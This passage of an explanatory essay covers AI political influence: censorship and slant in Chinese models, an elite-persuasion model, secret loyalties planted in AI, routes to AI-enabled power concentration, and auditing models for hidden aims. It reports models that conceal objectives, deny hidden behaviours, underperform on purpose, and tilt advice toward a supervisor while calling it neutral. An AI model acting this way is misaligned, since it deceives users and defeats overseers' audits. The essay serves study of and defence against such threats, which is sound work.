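The models also gave some false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Completely inaccurate answers made up 8% to 22% of the total for the Chinese models and 6% to 10% for the others. Because these ranges overlap, the evidence that the Chinese models give more false answers is weaker than the evidence that they refuse more often.

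Chinese training data could explain part of the gap, because decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese internet. But a model that only lacked information in Chinese should do much better in English, and the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests the Chinese models were not just more cautious or less capable in general.

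ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models, and it was the only one whose version dated from before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with the rules having caused the refusals, but one model is too little evidence to be sure, and ChatGLM's academic origins may also have made it more open. Pan and Xu say that their comparison cannot establish causation. The regulator's reports are better evidence that at least some companies changed their models because the state told them to.

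### Help with a petition

Total refusal rates depend heavily on which models a researcher compares. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models and found that refusal rates rose 18.4 percentage points more from non-political to political requests among Chinese models than among American ones. That difference could easily have been due to chance, and it vanished when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

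Their better experiment changed only the place names and the word for the government in each request. A person might ask for help with a lawful, peaceful campaign in Beijing and Shanghai, in Washington and Atlanta, or in two invented cities. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the campaign was in China. General caution can't explain the difference, because the requests were otherwise identical. The experiment shows that the models treat Chinese politics differently, but not whether the cause is the law, the training data or a company's own choice.

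The models also refused more often to help people organise a petition campaign than to help them write a statement of opinion, even when the campaign supported the government. Chinese censors have treated social media in a similar way. Earlier research found that they often left harsh criticism alone but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

The match is imperfect, because the models also refused some criticism that involved no organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests, the models could tell such criticism from requests that involved organising. Companies have reason to refuse more than the state requires, because allowing too much risks punishment, while blocking too much only annoys users. Some of the censorship may come from this caution rather than from any official's decision.

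These restrictions affect decisions as well as knowledge. A woman who can't find out about a protest can't choose to join it, and she may give up on a petition if she can't get help with it. But withholding an answer doesn't push her toward any particular opinion the way a GoLaxy persona would.

Chinese models can also favour China in the answers they give. Waight and colleagues compared R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with GPT-4o and found that R1 gave the answer more favourable to China for 99% of their questions. solomonmg reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine recent models in both Chinese and English, and that its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Chinese state media in the training data would be a better explanation if the model favoured China only when answering in Chinese. Since other models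 were presumably trained on much the same web pages, some of DeepSeek's favourable slant probably comes from choices its developer made, though nobody outside the company knows whether an official asked for them.

The restrictions can also affect people with no interest in politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong. Companies abroad can build products on Chinese models, and Liu and colleagues found that downloadable models also treated requests about China differently. A travel app in another country could therefore have the same gaps without its makers or users knowing.

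## Using AI influence to gain or keep power

The Chinese state uses propaganda and censorship to protect power it already has. AI influence might also help someone gain power, or keep it in a country that holds real elections. Researchers have described two ways this could happen. The first is an economic model in which a ruling group can pay to change public opinion. In the second, an AI model secretly serves one person, company or government. Both are mostly about what could happen in the future.

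### Paying to change public opinion

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what kind of public a ruling elite would want if AI let it change people's minds cheaply. In his model, the elite chooses between two policies in every period, such as raising or lowering immigration. It can carry out the one it prefers only if at least half the public supports that policy, and it can pay to raise or lower this support. Converting a few people costs little, but the cost rises faster than the number of people converted. Opinion stays where the elite left it until somebody pays to move it again.

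The elite doesn't know what it will want in future. Events decide at random which policy it prefers in each period, so a government that wants more immigration this year may want less after a recession. It spends money on opinion so as to make this total as large as possible:

value of getting the policies it prefers − cost of changing opinion

Later periods count for somewhat less than the current one.

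Kunievsky leaves the elite's motives open. The mathematics is the same whether the elite is a well-meaning government that sees the best policy before voters do or a small group enriching itself at everyone else's expense.

### Why the model predicts a divided public

If 100 voters support a policy by 51 to 49, the elite can reverse the majority by converting 2 of them. If they support it by 80 to 20, the elite has to convert 31. In Kunievsky's simulations, the cost rises with the square of the number converted, so the second reversal would cost about 240 times as much as the first. An elite that may have to change course is therefore better off with a nearly even split than with a large majority, even if that majority currently agrees with it.

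The elite may even pay to weaken its own support. Suppose that getting its way is worth 400 units in any year, that converting a number of voters costs the square of that number, and that 60 of 100 voters back the policy it wants now. There is an even chance that it will want the opposite next year. If it does nothing now and its preference changes, it must convert 10 voters to reach a tie, at a cost of 100, so its expected cost is 50. If it instead turns three supporters against the policy now, it spends 9 and would have to convert only seven voters next year, at a cost of 49. Its expected total is 9 plus half of 49, or 33.5, so it saves money by weakening support for a policy it is still carrying out.

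Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". If *p* is the share of people who support a policy before the elite acts and *q* is the share afterwards, he proves that the elite's best choice always satisfies

|*q* − ½| ≤ |*p* − ½|

In words, the elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split.

Cheaper persuasion strengthens the effect. With 80 supporters, the elite in the example would leave them alone, because a later reversal would cost 900 and the policy is worth only 400. If AI cut the price of persuasion to a quarter, that reversal would cost 225, and the elite would do best to persuade ten of its supporters to switch sides immediately. The effect is also stronger when the elite cares more about the future or has more to gain from each policy. It is usually weaker when the elite can predict what it will want, because it has less to insure against.

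### When two rivals take turns

The prediction changes when two elites that always want opposite policies alternate in power. An evenly split public is easy for the current elite to sway, but just as easy for the rival who governs next. The current elite may therefore try to build a majority so large that the rival won't find it worth the effort to reverse. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock".

In the same example, the rival would spend at most 400 to get its way, which buys 20 converts, so a majority of 70 would be safe. Raising support from 60 to 70 costs the elite 100 and gives it an even chance of a policy worth 400 next year, when it would otherwise get nothing. The chance is only even because the policy is locked in, and by next year the elite may want the other one. A lone elite would have cut the same majority from 60 to 57, so competition gives the elite a reason to unite people when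 it would otherwise divide them.

This benefit disappears when persuasion is very cheap. At a quarter of the price, the rival could afford 40 converts, so only a majority of 90 would be safe. Moving from 60 to 90 would cost 225, more than the 200 it would be worth on average. In Kunievsky's simulations of many turns, both elites went back to dividing the public when persuasion was cheap enough, because neither could stop the other from overturning its majority. Rivalry between elites may therefore keep a society from being divided only while persuasion is expensive.

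### Can anyone control opinion this well?

The model contains no data on real governments, and the experiments on AI persuasion cast doubt on one of its main assumptions, that changes in public opinion last. An elite has a reason to prepare the public in advance only if they do. In the longest follow-up, most of the effect of talking with an AI had faded within ten months. If the three supporters in the example changed back before the next decision, the elite would have wasted its 9 units and should have waited. It could keep repeating its message, but it would have to spend more units each time.

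The elite in the model also sets public support at exactly the level it wants, but real influence is much less precise. Elon Musk's company, for example, could not make all of its own chatbot's answers move in one direction. The version with a single elite also leaves out the newspapers, opposition parties and friends that voters hear from.

One reply, suggested by Kunievsky's own reasoning, is that an elite doesn't need lasting or precise control when the public is already evenly split. Persuading two people in a hundred is enough, and they only have to stay persuaded until the vote. Weak persuasion could therefore decide close contests even if it could never build or break a large majority. The other side can also use weak persuasion, and probably will in an open election.

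The word "polarization" may also make the prediction sound worse than it is. A town that splits 51 to 49 over a bus lane is almost as polarized as possible in the model, even if nobody there is angry. Kunievsky notes that researchers also study hostility between groups, which can grow without any change in their views on policy. His model leaves out the harm division can do, such as political violence. A government that took this harm into account would have less reason to divide people.

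A divided public also wouldn't be good evidence that an elite had planned the division. GoLaxy, for example, wanted to exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters to damage a particular party, not to keep its options open.

### Models with a secret loyalty

Kunievsky's elite has to influence the whole electorate, but someone who controlled the advice that officials receive could shape policy through far fewer people. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) describe a model whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, whom they call the *principal*, and whose operators, auditors and users have not been told this. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the research group Forethought, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

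Secret loyalties vary in two ways. The first is when the model acts on the loyalty, which can be only on a particular cue or whenever it sees an opportunity. The second is how freely it acts, since it may do one fixed thing or choose whatever would help most. These invented examples show the combinations:

| | Does one fixed thing | Chooses what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acts only on a cue | Recommends one supplier when a ministry compares bids for trucks | When a certain minister's budget comes up, finds some way to defend it |
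| Looks for chances everywhere | Adds a kind word about one politician wherever it fits | Considers in every task how it could help that politician |

The last kind is the most worrying, because it could help its principal in situations nobody foresaw. It would also be the hardest to describe to an inspector, since it might never do the same thing twice. Kwon and colleagues report that small test models with secret loyalties have passed checks by outsiders who could only question them.

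A company can also be open about its model's loyalty. It might publish a rule that its assistant should recommend the company's own products, or advertise a conservative chatbot, as Gab does. Users who dislike the bias can then switch to another model, journalists can criticise the company, and lawmakers can restrict what it does. Kwon and colleagues argue that these pressures may be enough to limit open loyalties but not secret ones, which are meant to avoid them. Secrecy probably also makes a model more persuasive, since people in an earlier experiment were harder to persuade once they had heard that the model was politically biased.

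### Who might want one

The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names two main groups, governments and the leaders of AI companies. Company leaders have access to the systems that train models and may be able to bypass the monitoring that applies to their staff. They are also likely to be among the last people their companies replace with AI. A state with agents inside a foreign company could influence a model that millions of the country's people use.

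The essay imagines a version of Claude that serves Kim Jong Un. This version answers 99% of questions helpfully and honestly, but in conversations about Korea, sanctions or nuclear policy, it nudges people toward North Korea's view. This would be the kind of steering that Anthropic's analysts experienced, except that a foreign ruler would have chosen the direction.

Someone tampering with an AI model might more readily make it loyal to himself than give it a set of political beliefs. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that few people could write down everything they value, and that their wishes change. A loyal model can find out what the person it serves wants now. The essay also suggests that among people who could tamper with a model, selfish ones greatly outnumber committed extremists.

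Models can also favour someone without anybody planning it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models in a simulated organisation and found that they tilted their recommendations toward the personal interests of their supervisor, such as a chief executive. They did this without being told to favour the supervisor, and even when told to be objective. They often presented the result as neutral business advice. Grok's searches for Musk's opinions were also unplanned, if xAI's explanation is right.

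An accidental loyalty is usually less dangerous than a deliberate one, because no one has planned to use it. A chief executive who discovered one might have it removed. But if such accidents are common, anyone who plants a loyalty deliberately can more easily pass it off as an accident. A model whose answers are too favorable to its developer's chief executive could have learned this from flattering documents. Discovering the bias would therefore justify investigating the model, but it would prove little about the executive.

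### Persuading people or replacing them

Secret loyalties are part of a wider argument that AI could give very few people nearly all political power. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from the fact that large projects have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. The leader of such a project has to convince these people that it is good, or at least acceptable, but a leader with enough capable AI workers would not have to.

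80,000 Hours describes three ways AI could concentrate power. A small group could seize control of a government, perhaps with military AI systems that obey one person. A company or country could become so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain it. Powerful people could also stop others from understanding what is happening and organising against it, through secrecy, biased AI advisers and persuasion campaigns. The analysis calls this "epistemic interference".

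Only the third route depends mainly on influencing what people believe, and 80,000 Hours thinks it probably wouldn't be enough by itself. The first two make people's consent less necessary. For example, a machine trained to obey the president might fire on a crowd when soldiers could refuse, and workers can't exert pressure by striking if nobody needs their work.

In some versions of the argument, people lose power without anyone persuading them or seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content than one funded by taxes on their wages. Competition would push companies and governments to replace people step by step, because those that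 refused would fall behind. Voting might continue but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues think economic power would also shape public opinion, so influence would still speed up the process.

Governments can also use AI for repression without changing anyone's mind. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that support authoritarian practices in different kinds of regime. The six practices included controlling information, coercion, and acting against opponents before they have done anything. The design features that made these practices easier, such as weak oversight and combining large amounts of data, did not depend on advanced or even accurate AI.

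Persuasion would matter most before AI has replaced the people who could resist, because until then anyone seizing power has to deal with officers, officials and voters who can refuse. In several past coups, according to 80,000 Hours, a few battalions succeeded by persuading other forces not to intervene. Persuading people to stay at home for a few days is easier than winning their loyalty. The effects of AI persuasion fade, which is a serious problem for Kunievsky's elite but would hardly matter to a plotter who needed a week. But the officers would have a great deal at stake and time to ask each other, and no experiment comes close to testing whether an AI could persuade people in that position.

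### Advice in place of propaganda

AI influence could also concentrate power without anyone addressing the public. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI supplies the AI advisers for a council that directs American AI development. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict a collapse if he goes ahead. Citizens ask their personal AI assistants about the merger, and the assistants, most of which come from the merging companies, argue that it serves the nation. The president's proposal is quietly dropped.

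In this story, a few people accept an analysis that they can't easily check, much as Anthropic's analysts accepted an agent's choice of method. No one has to adopt an ideology. This seems a more plausible use of AI influence than mass conversion, because the decisions are technical and the audience is small and has asked for the advice.

Government staff already use AI in ways that could influence their decisions. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, note that US agencies have adopted ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini under agreements signed in August 2025. Congressional staff use much the same products for background research, summaries of bills and first drafts. When a staff member asks for policy options, the answer lists one option first and includes only some of the evidence. A small bias could have a large effect if offices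 in every branch of government rely on the same few models.

People can worry about this without believing in superintelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover. But TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will stand between people and all their information. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours analysis, told the organization that control over information and people's ideological commitments could help leave a handful of people in charge of important political decisions.

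### How likely is it?

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that AI far more capable than humans arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. It combines gut feelings with a simple model that itself runs on gut feelings, so it mostly records one careful person's opinion.

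Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentrated power isn't necessarily permanent, so anyone who predicts permanent power has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Courts, elections, competitors and disobedient employees have ended many attempts to keep power, including some that began with large advantages. 80,000 Hours replies that strikes and uprisings would lose their force in a fully automated economy, and that AI systems could preserve a dictator's aims after his death. That reply is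 strong once automation is complete, but it doesn't show that people would fail to act in the years before.

### Competition between companies and models

Competition is one reason to expect that attempts to gain power through AI influence would be kept in check. Today's powerful people have a lot to lose if somebody else takes control, and they will resist. If several companies offer equally good models, no single owner decides what everyone hears. 80,000 Hours accepts that power may stay spread out for these reasons, or because abilities such as persuasion turn out to be limited. But it argues that people can resist only if they can tell what is going on, and they may not be able to if AI develops very quickly or in secret.

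Rival models could also help expose a planted loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that a person who tampers with one company's model is unlikely to have tampered with all the others. A government could therefore give the same question to Claude, Gemini and GPT and investigate when one gives a different answer. In the Apex scenario, an assistant from a third company might have flagged the weak forecast of economic collapse.

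This check fails if one actor can influence every company, or if one company gets so far ahead that no other model can evaluate its model's work. The essay's author thinks such a lead is more likely than not, because AI that does AI research could widen a small lead. Agreement between models can also mislead, since rival chatbots already share some political leanings. And a model that acts on its loyalty once in ten thousand conversations would rarely cause a disagreement that the check could detect.

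### Employees who speak out

Large conspiracies are hard to keep secret. A single discontented employee seems to have exposed GoLaxy. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, describe how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on pre-training there and at OpenAI. He accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", and researchers still at Anthropic publicly echoed parts of his warning.

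Coxon objected to how fast the company was moving, which everyone there could see, but only one or two people might know about a secret loyalty planted in an AI system. As AI takes over more of companies' work, they may also employ fewer people who could discover such a loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that an attacker would have an AI system do the technical work, and so would not need human accomplices.

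An attacker who did this would still have to give the AI clear instructions. The essay therefore proposes monitoring what people write to a company's internal AI systems, which should be easier than monitoring a very capable AI's own work. But an attacker who runs the company may be able to exempt himself from the monitoring. An employee who noticed the exemption would need a safe way to report it, which is why 80,000 Hours recommends stronger legal protection for whistleblowers.

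### The defenders' other advantages

People who plant a loyalty in an AI model face difficulties that don't arise when a model develops bad goals by accident. They have to interfere with its training, which can leave traces in data, logs or records of changes. They also have careers and reputations to lose, so the threat of punishment may deter them. If investigators trace an attempt to the people responsible, they can stop them from trying again.

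Investigators can also narrow their search to the people an AI might secretly be loyal to. The same essay counts about 25 who deserve close attention, mostly senior officials and company leaders, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. Looking for loyalty to each of them is a much narrower task than looking for any hidden goal.

Like every developer, the planter also has trouble giving a model exactly the goal he intends. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes how he could fail. He helps the model gain control because he believes it is loyal to him, then discovers that it has a different goal. That risk might put off a prudent person, but according to the essay it probably wouldn't stop everyone, since some people might accept a 90% chance of disaster for a 10% chance of commanding a superintelligent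 servant.

These advantages also shrink against a capable opponent. A secret loyalty, unlike an accidental bad goal, has someone behind it who can learn which tests the defenders use and keep adjusting the model until it passes them. Foreign agents are hard to identify and harder to prosecute. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* concludes that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental bad goals, but only if companies put the security and monitoring in place, which its author isn't confident they have done.

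### Who would look for loyalty to the government?

Governments seem like the natural choice to check AI models for loyalty to someone else. In the United States, the Commerce Department has a centre for testing AI, and the National Security Agency has its own experts. TVW reports that President Trump chose a voluntary partnership in which developers let US intelligence agencies examine leading models before release. These agencies have good reason to look for a model that secretly serves China or its own developer.

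Dillingham and colleagues point out that every US institution now in a position to test leading models for hidden aims belongs to the executive branch, which keeps its evaluations classified. These institutions have much less reason to look for a model that secretly serves the president than for one that serves someone else. An official who wanted a loyal model would have his own subordinates testing for it. If nonplus is right that most of the risk involves heads of government, this is the most important gap in the defences.

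The executive branch also has leverage over AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licences for the chips they depend on, and other agencies can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues cite the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court found that pressure unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not decide whether the government had broken the law.

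A company that hopes for a government contract or a quick approval could guess what would please officials and adjust its model without being asked, much as Chinese companies may censor more than the state requires. Journalists and courts would then have no order to find, and it would be harder to tell a planted loyalty from ordinary commercial caution.

Leaving oversight to the companies makes it hard to check the companies' own leaders. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026. The commitment assigns audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the right to receive reports or impose penalties. A board might catch a disloyal engineer, but it is poorly placed to investigate a chief executive who dominates it. Stricter government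 supervision would help with that problem, but it would increase the risk of officials misusing the models by giving them more control.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, with a legal right to test the models that government offices use and a duty to report what it finds. They argue that companies might welcome this, since a company pressured to plant a loyalty in a model could answer that the testers would discover it. The proposal would at least separate the power to train a model from the power to inspect it. It would work less well when the president's party also controls Congress. The testers would also need deep access to the models, because outsiders who can only ask questions have already missed loyalties in small models.

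Congress is slow, so they suggest that independent researchers start testing the commercial models that anyone can use now. Many officials use the same models, and companies would attract attention if they later shut the researchers out. These tests could not cover versions that run only on classified military networks, where a model's loyalty to one official could do the most damage.

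## Judging a designer's intent from what a system does

Some people argue that tools for controlling how people think probably already exist, because powerful organisations have everything they need to build them. A writer using the name trevor argued this in a 2023 series of posts on the internet forum LessWrong, including *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation*. The inference is bold because it goes from what companies and governments could do, and might want to do, to what they are doing.

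### From ability and motive to a secret programme

The argument is that evolution did not prepare the human brain for modern technology, so the brain probably has weaknesses that nobody has catalogued, much as software has flaws its makers don't know about. Academic psychologists find such weaknesses slowly because they can fund only so many studies. A social media company can watch millions of people in the same setting, record how fast they scroll past each post, and have an algorithm try combinations of posts until one changes their behaviour, without anyone needing to understand why it works.

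The largest technology companies, trevor argues, already use such methods to sell products and keep people scrolling, so they must have noticed that they could steer people in other directions too. American and Chinese intelligence agencies see information warfare as a way to win conflicts, and each side fears falling behind. The agencies can hire people from the companies or get hold of the data. They would also keep the work secret, because it depends on people not knowing that they are test subjects. From this, trevor concludes that the tools have probably existed for years and that anyone who thinks our minds are safe should have to prove it.

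His main example is a trick that uses people's fear of losing status. If the most visible supporters of an idea are people everyone looks down on, others will avoid the idea to protect their own standing. He was more than 70% confident that this is common and that governments or intelligence agencies do it on purpose.

One commenter replied that almost nothing in the post was true. He said that people have used the trick throughout history, that AI companies are too busy building AI to bother with it, and that most online manipulation is meant to sell things. He also rejected the comparison with software. He argued that a hidden flaw in an operating system can give an attacker complete control of a computer, whereas junk food, which exploits a weakness in human appetite, might make someone eat 5% more. Another commenter thought there was about a 70% chance that somebody had used the trick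 deliberately, but saw no evidence that it was widespread or that AI companies used it.

A defender of the post answered that religions, political parties and nations already get people to act against their own interests. This is a fair reply to the 5% figure, because influence can be strong without being total. But these institutions used no secret technology, so their success isn't evidence that the technology exists.

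### Where the argument fails

The claim about ability is partly right, since an automated search found ways to steer people in the button tasks. But the program controlled every reward in those tasks, and personal information barely helped the political chatbots. Neither result comes close to control over what someone thinks.

The inference that a system exists because someone has the ability and motive to build it is much weaker. Organisations often never build something they want and can afford, because it turns out to be too difficult, too risky or less useful than something else. Doubts also add up over a long argument. If each of five steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 33% likely.

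trevor says his view would be weaker if governments had been too incompetent to notice what was possible, or if the engineering had proved too hard even for the largest companies. GoLaxy's trouble with creating fake Facebook accounts partly fits the second possibility, but we can infer little about the best-funded intelligence agencies from one firm that was short of money.

The appeal to secrecy weakens the argument most. If secrecy explains why nobody has seen the tools, then failing to find them can never count against the theory. Moreover, trevor concedes that a world where powerful people had such tools would look much like one where they didn't. If so, how the world looks is no evidence either way, and his confidence has to come from his starting assumptions.

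Who should bear the burden of proof depends on the decision. Covering a webcam takes almost no effort, so it may be sensible even if the danger is unlikely, but accusing a company of running a secret programme requires evidence about that company.

### Four marks of manipulation

Judging a designer's intent is difficult partly because we have to decide what the evidence should show. Carroll and colleagues describe four characteristics that writers use to define manipulation by AI systems: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

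Researchers can check whether an AI assistant has an incentive to influence people by drawing a diagram with arrows from its messages to whatever they affect, and from there to its reward in training. If a message can make a user anxious, anxiety can lead the user to sign a loan, and signed loans earn reward, then the assistant has an incentive to make people anxious. The diagram can't show whether the assistant has learned to do so.

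*Intent* here means the system's own planning toward an objective. Carroll and colleagues include it to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. For example, an assistant that is still trying out replies at random might frighten a user into taking out a loan once and never do it again.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them whether they noticed is unreliable, because the question may prompt them to say they did.

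Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A user who took out a loan might have done so anyway, and the loan might have been good for her. Harm is even harder to judge when political opinions change, since people change their minds without any AI, and somebody has to decide which changes are bad.

Carroll and colleagues do not combine the marks into a final definition, because each has problems. Some people have proposed avoiding the dispute about harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. By that definition, a maths tutor that picks exercises to change what a pupil believes about fractions would be manipulative.

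### Would it act differently if its influence worked differently?

Intent is the hardest mark to test, because nobody can read a language model's plans directly from its weights. Carroll and colleagues suggest a *counterfactual test*, which examines what the system would do if the facts were different. They draw on work by Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent roughly as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

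Suppose the loan assistant often tells anxious users that their friends are getting ahead of them. Researchers could train a copy of it with simulated users who close the app when they read this. If the copy drops the line and finds another way to sell loans, the original probably used the line because it helped sell loans. If the copy keeps using the line even as sales collapse, the line is more likely a habit picked up from human writing.

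The copy needs a chance to learn that the effect has changed. A model that no longer learns may keep repeating a line it learned because the line sold loans. Outsiders can rarely retrain a company's model, so they would have to use a weaker test, in which they vary how users react during a conversation and watch whether the assistant changes its approach.

Passing the test would tell us about the system, not its designer. The small model that Williams and colleagues trained would probably pass, because it saved its harmful advice for the simulated users who rewarded it, although nobody had told it to. Conversely, a shopkeeper might program a chatbot to end every conversation with the false claim that only two items are left. The shopkeeper clearly means to mislead people, but the chatbot would fail the test because it would repeat the claim even if this drove every customer away.

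However, we can also ask whether the designer would have acted differently if the effect had been different. If the makers of a companion app removed guilt-inducing farewells only once these began to drive customers away, they had probably kept the farewells for the money.

### How much a slant proves

Most of the time, outsiders have only a chatbot's answers. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief when evidence comes in, gives a way to work out how much those answers prove:

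odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the slant is deliberate ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose that before looking at any answers, you think the odds that a company has deliberately slanted its chatbot are 1 to 9. Out of 1,000 such chatbots, you would expect 100 to be deliberately slanted and 900 not to be.

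You then find that the chatbot leans toward its owner's side of politics in general. Suppose this happens in 90% of the deliberate cases, but also in 45% of the others, because their training data leans that way. You would see it in 90 deliberate cases and 405 others, so the chance that this slant is deliberate is 90 out of 495, or 18%. That is up from 10%, but an accident is still much more likely.

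Suppose instead that the chatbot answers like its rivals on most subjects but departs from them on the one subject where its owner holds a strong and unusual view. If this happens in 60% of deliberate cases and 3% of others, you would see it in 60 of 100 deliberate cases and 27 of 900 others. The chance that it is deliberate is then 60 out of 87, or 69%.

| Evidence | Seen if deliberate | Seen if not | Chance that it is deliberate |
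|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 10% |
| Ability to persuade people | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| General slant | 90% | 45% | 18% |
| Narrow match with the owner's view | 60% | 3% | 69% |

The narrow match is less common in deliberate cases, but it is much better evidence of intent because it so rarely happens by accident. A model's ability to persuade people is not evidence of intent, since a capable model can do this whatever its designer wants. For example, all five models in the bookshop experiment could sell covertly.

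This estimate depends mostly on the 3% figure, which nobody has measured. If models often look up their owner's opinions without being told to, as xAI says Grok did, accidental matches are more common than they seem. If the figure is 15% rather than 3%, the chance that the match is deliberate falls from 69% to 31%.

Searching many subjects for a match makes the problem worse. If you check ten unrelated subjects, each with a 3% chance of an accidental match, you have a 26% chance of finding at least one. Even if a deliberate slant always produced a match, a match found this way would have about a 30% chance of being deliberate. An investigator should therefore choose the subject before looking at the answers.

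It would also be a mistake to multiply the effects of the general slant and the narrow match as if they were independent evidence. They overlap, because an answer that matches the owner's view on one subject also adds to the general slant.

### Better kinds of evidence

The same reasoning gives a rough ranking of the evidence an investigator might find, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it can show | Innocent explanation to rule out |
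|---|---|---|
| Ability alone | The system could influence people | Nearly all capable models can |
| Behaviour that varies with who benefits | The influence favours somebody | Flattering training data, or a model guessing what its owner would like |
| A change after an edit | Something the company did changed the answers | A side effect of an edit made for another reason |
| Training records | Which behaviour the company rewarded | The company chose the reward for another purpose |
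| Internal documents | What people at the company said they wanted | Boasting, or the view of one employee |

Behaviour that varies with who benefits is better evidence of a designer's intent than a general slant, because an investigator can test for it directly by changing only the name of the company or politician in a question. If the model treats the names differently, she still needs to find out why.

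When a system's behaviour changes after an edit, the change can be linked to something a person did at a known time. If restoring the old instructions brings back the old answers, the edit almost certainly caused the change. But this doesn't prove that the designer intended it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT suddenly start flattering users, which the company seems not to have wanted.

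Training records are better evidence of a designer's aim than the system's behavior is. A company that paid people to give high ratings to answers praising its chief executive would struggle to call the praise an accident. A record showing that the company rewarded long conversations would be more ambiguous, because the company may have taken length as a sign that people found the chatbot useful. Carroll and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Lauren Willis, also warn that companies that tailor what each person sees may produce so many versions that they can't monitor them all or recover them later.

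Internal documents can state a designer's aim outright, and a company would seldom write a plan for an aim it didn't have. The GoLaxy papers are the best example so far. Failing to find such a document proves little, because a chief executive can give an instruction without writing it down.

This ranking is only a rule of thumb, since a carefully controlled test of behaviour can be better evidence than a vague memo. Courts also have difficulty establishing intent in ordinary advertising. According to Carroll and colleagues, most US laws on deceptive trading don't require proof of intent because it is so hard to get, but courts still treat intent as key evidence.

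### Searching for an aim that someone planted

Researchers can test how well investigators identify a model's aim by planting one and asking others to find it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to seek high scores in ways its developers would not want, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the access that investigators need depends on what they are looking for. In another exercise from the same year, people who could only question the models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming.

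In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe both exercises and report a much larger test. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

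The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary questioning. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by using a second AI model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best ways of prompting. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points.

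Varying who is asking can help reveal what a system was designed to do. In one case, some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this on its own. One tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the users it invented repeatedly said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then posed as employees of different AI companies and discovered the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the version of the model.

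A technique meant to make the models more honest often led them to confess to faults they did not have. The investigator wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. A chatbot's confession that it serves its owner's interests may also be false.

These figures could be too pessimistic, because the investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. They could also be too optimistic because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, behaviour planted by a short round of extra training may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges more diffusely.

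In the terms of the Bayes example, the investigator also started out certain that someone had planted a hidden aim and only had to work out which one. An auditor of a commercial chatbot has to allow for the possibility that there is nothing to find. If she does find a bias, she would still need the company's records to discover who put it there.

### A law that covers effects as well as aims

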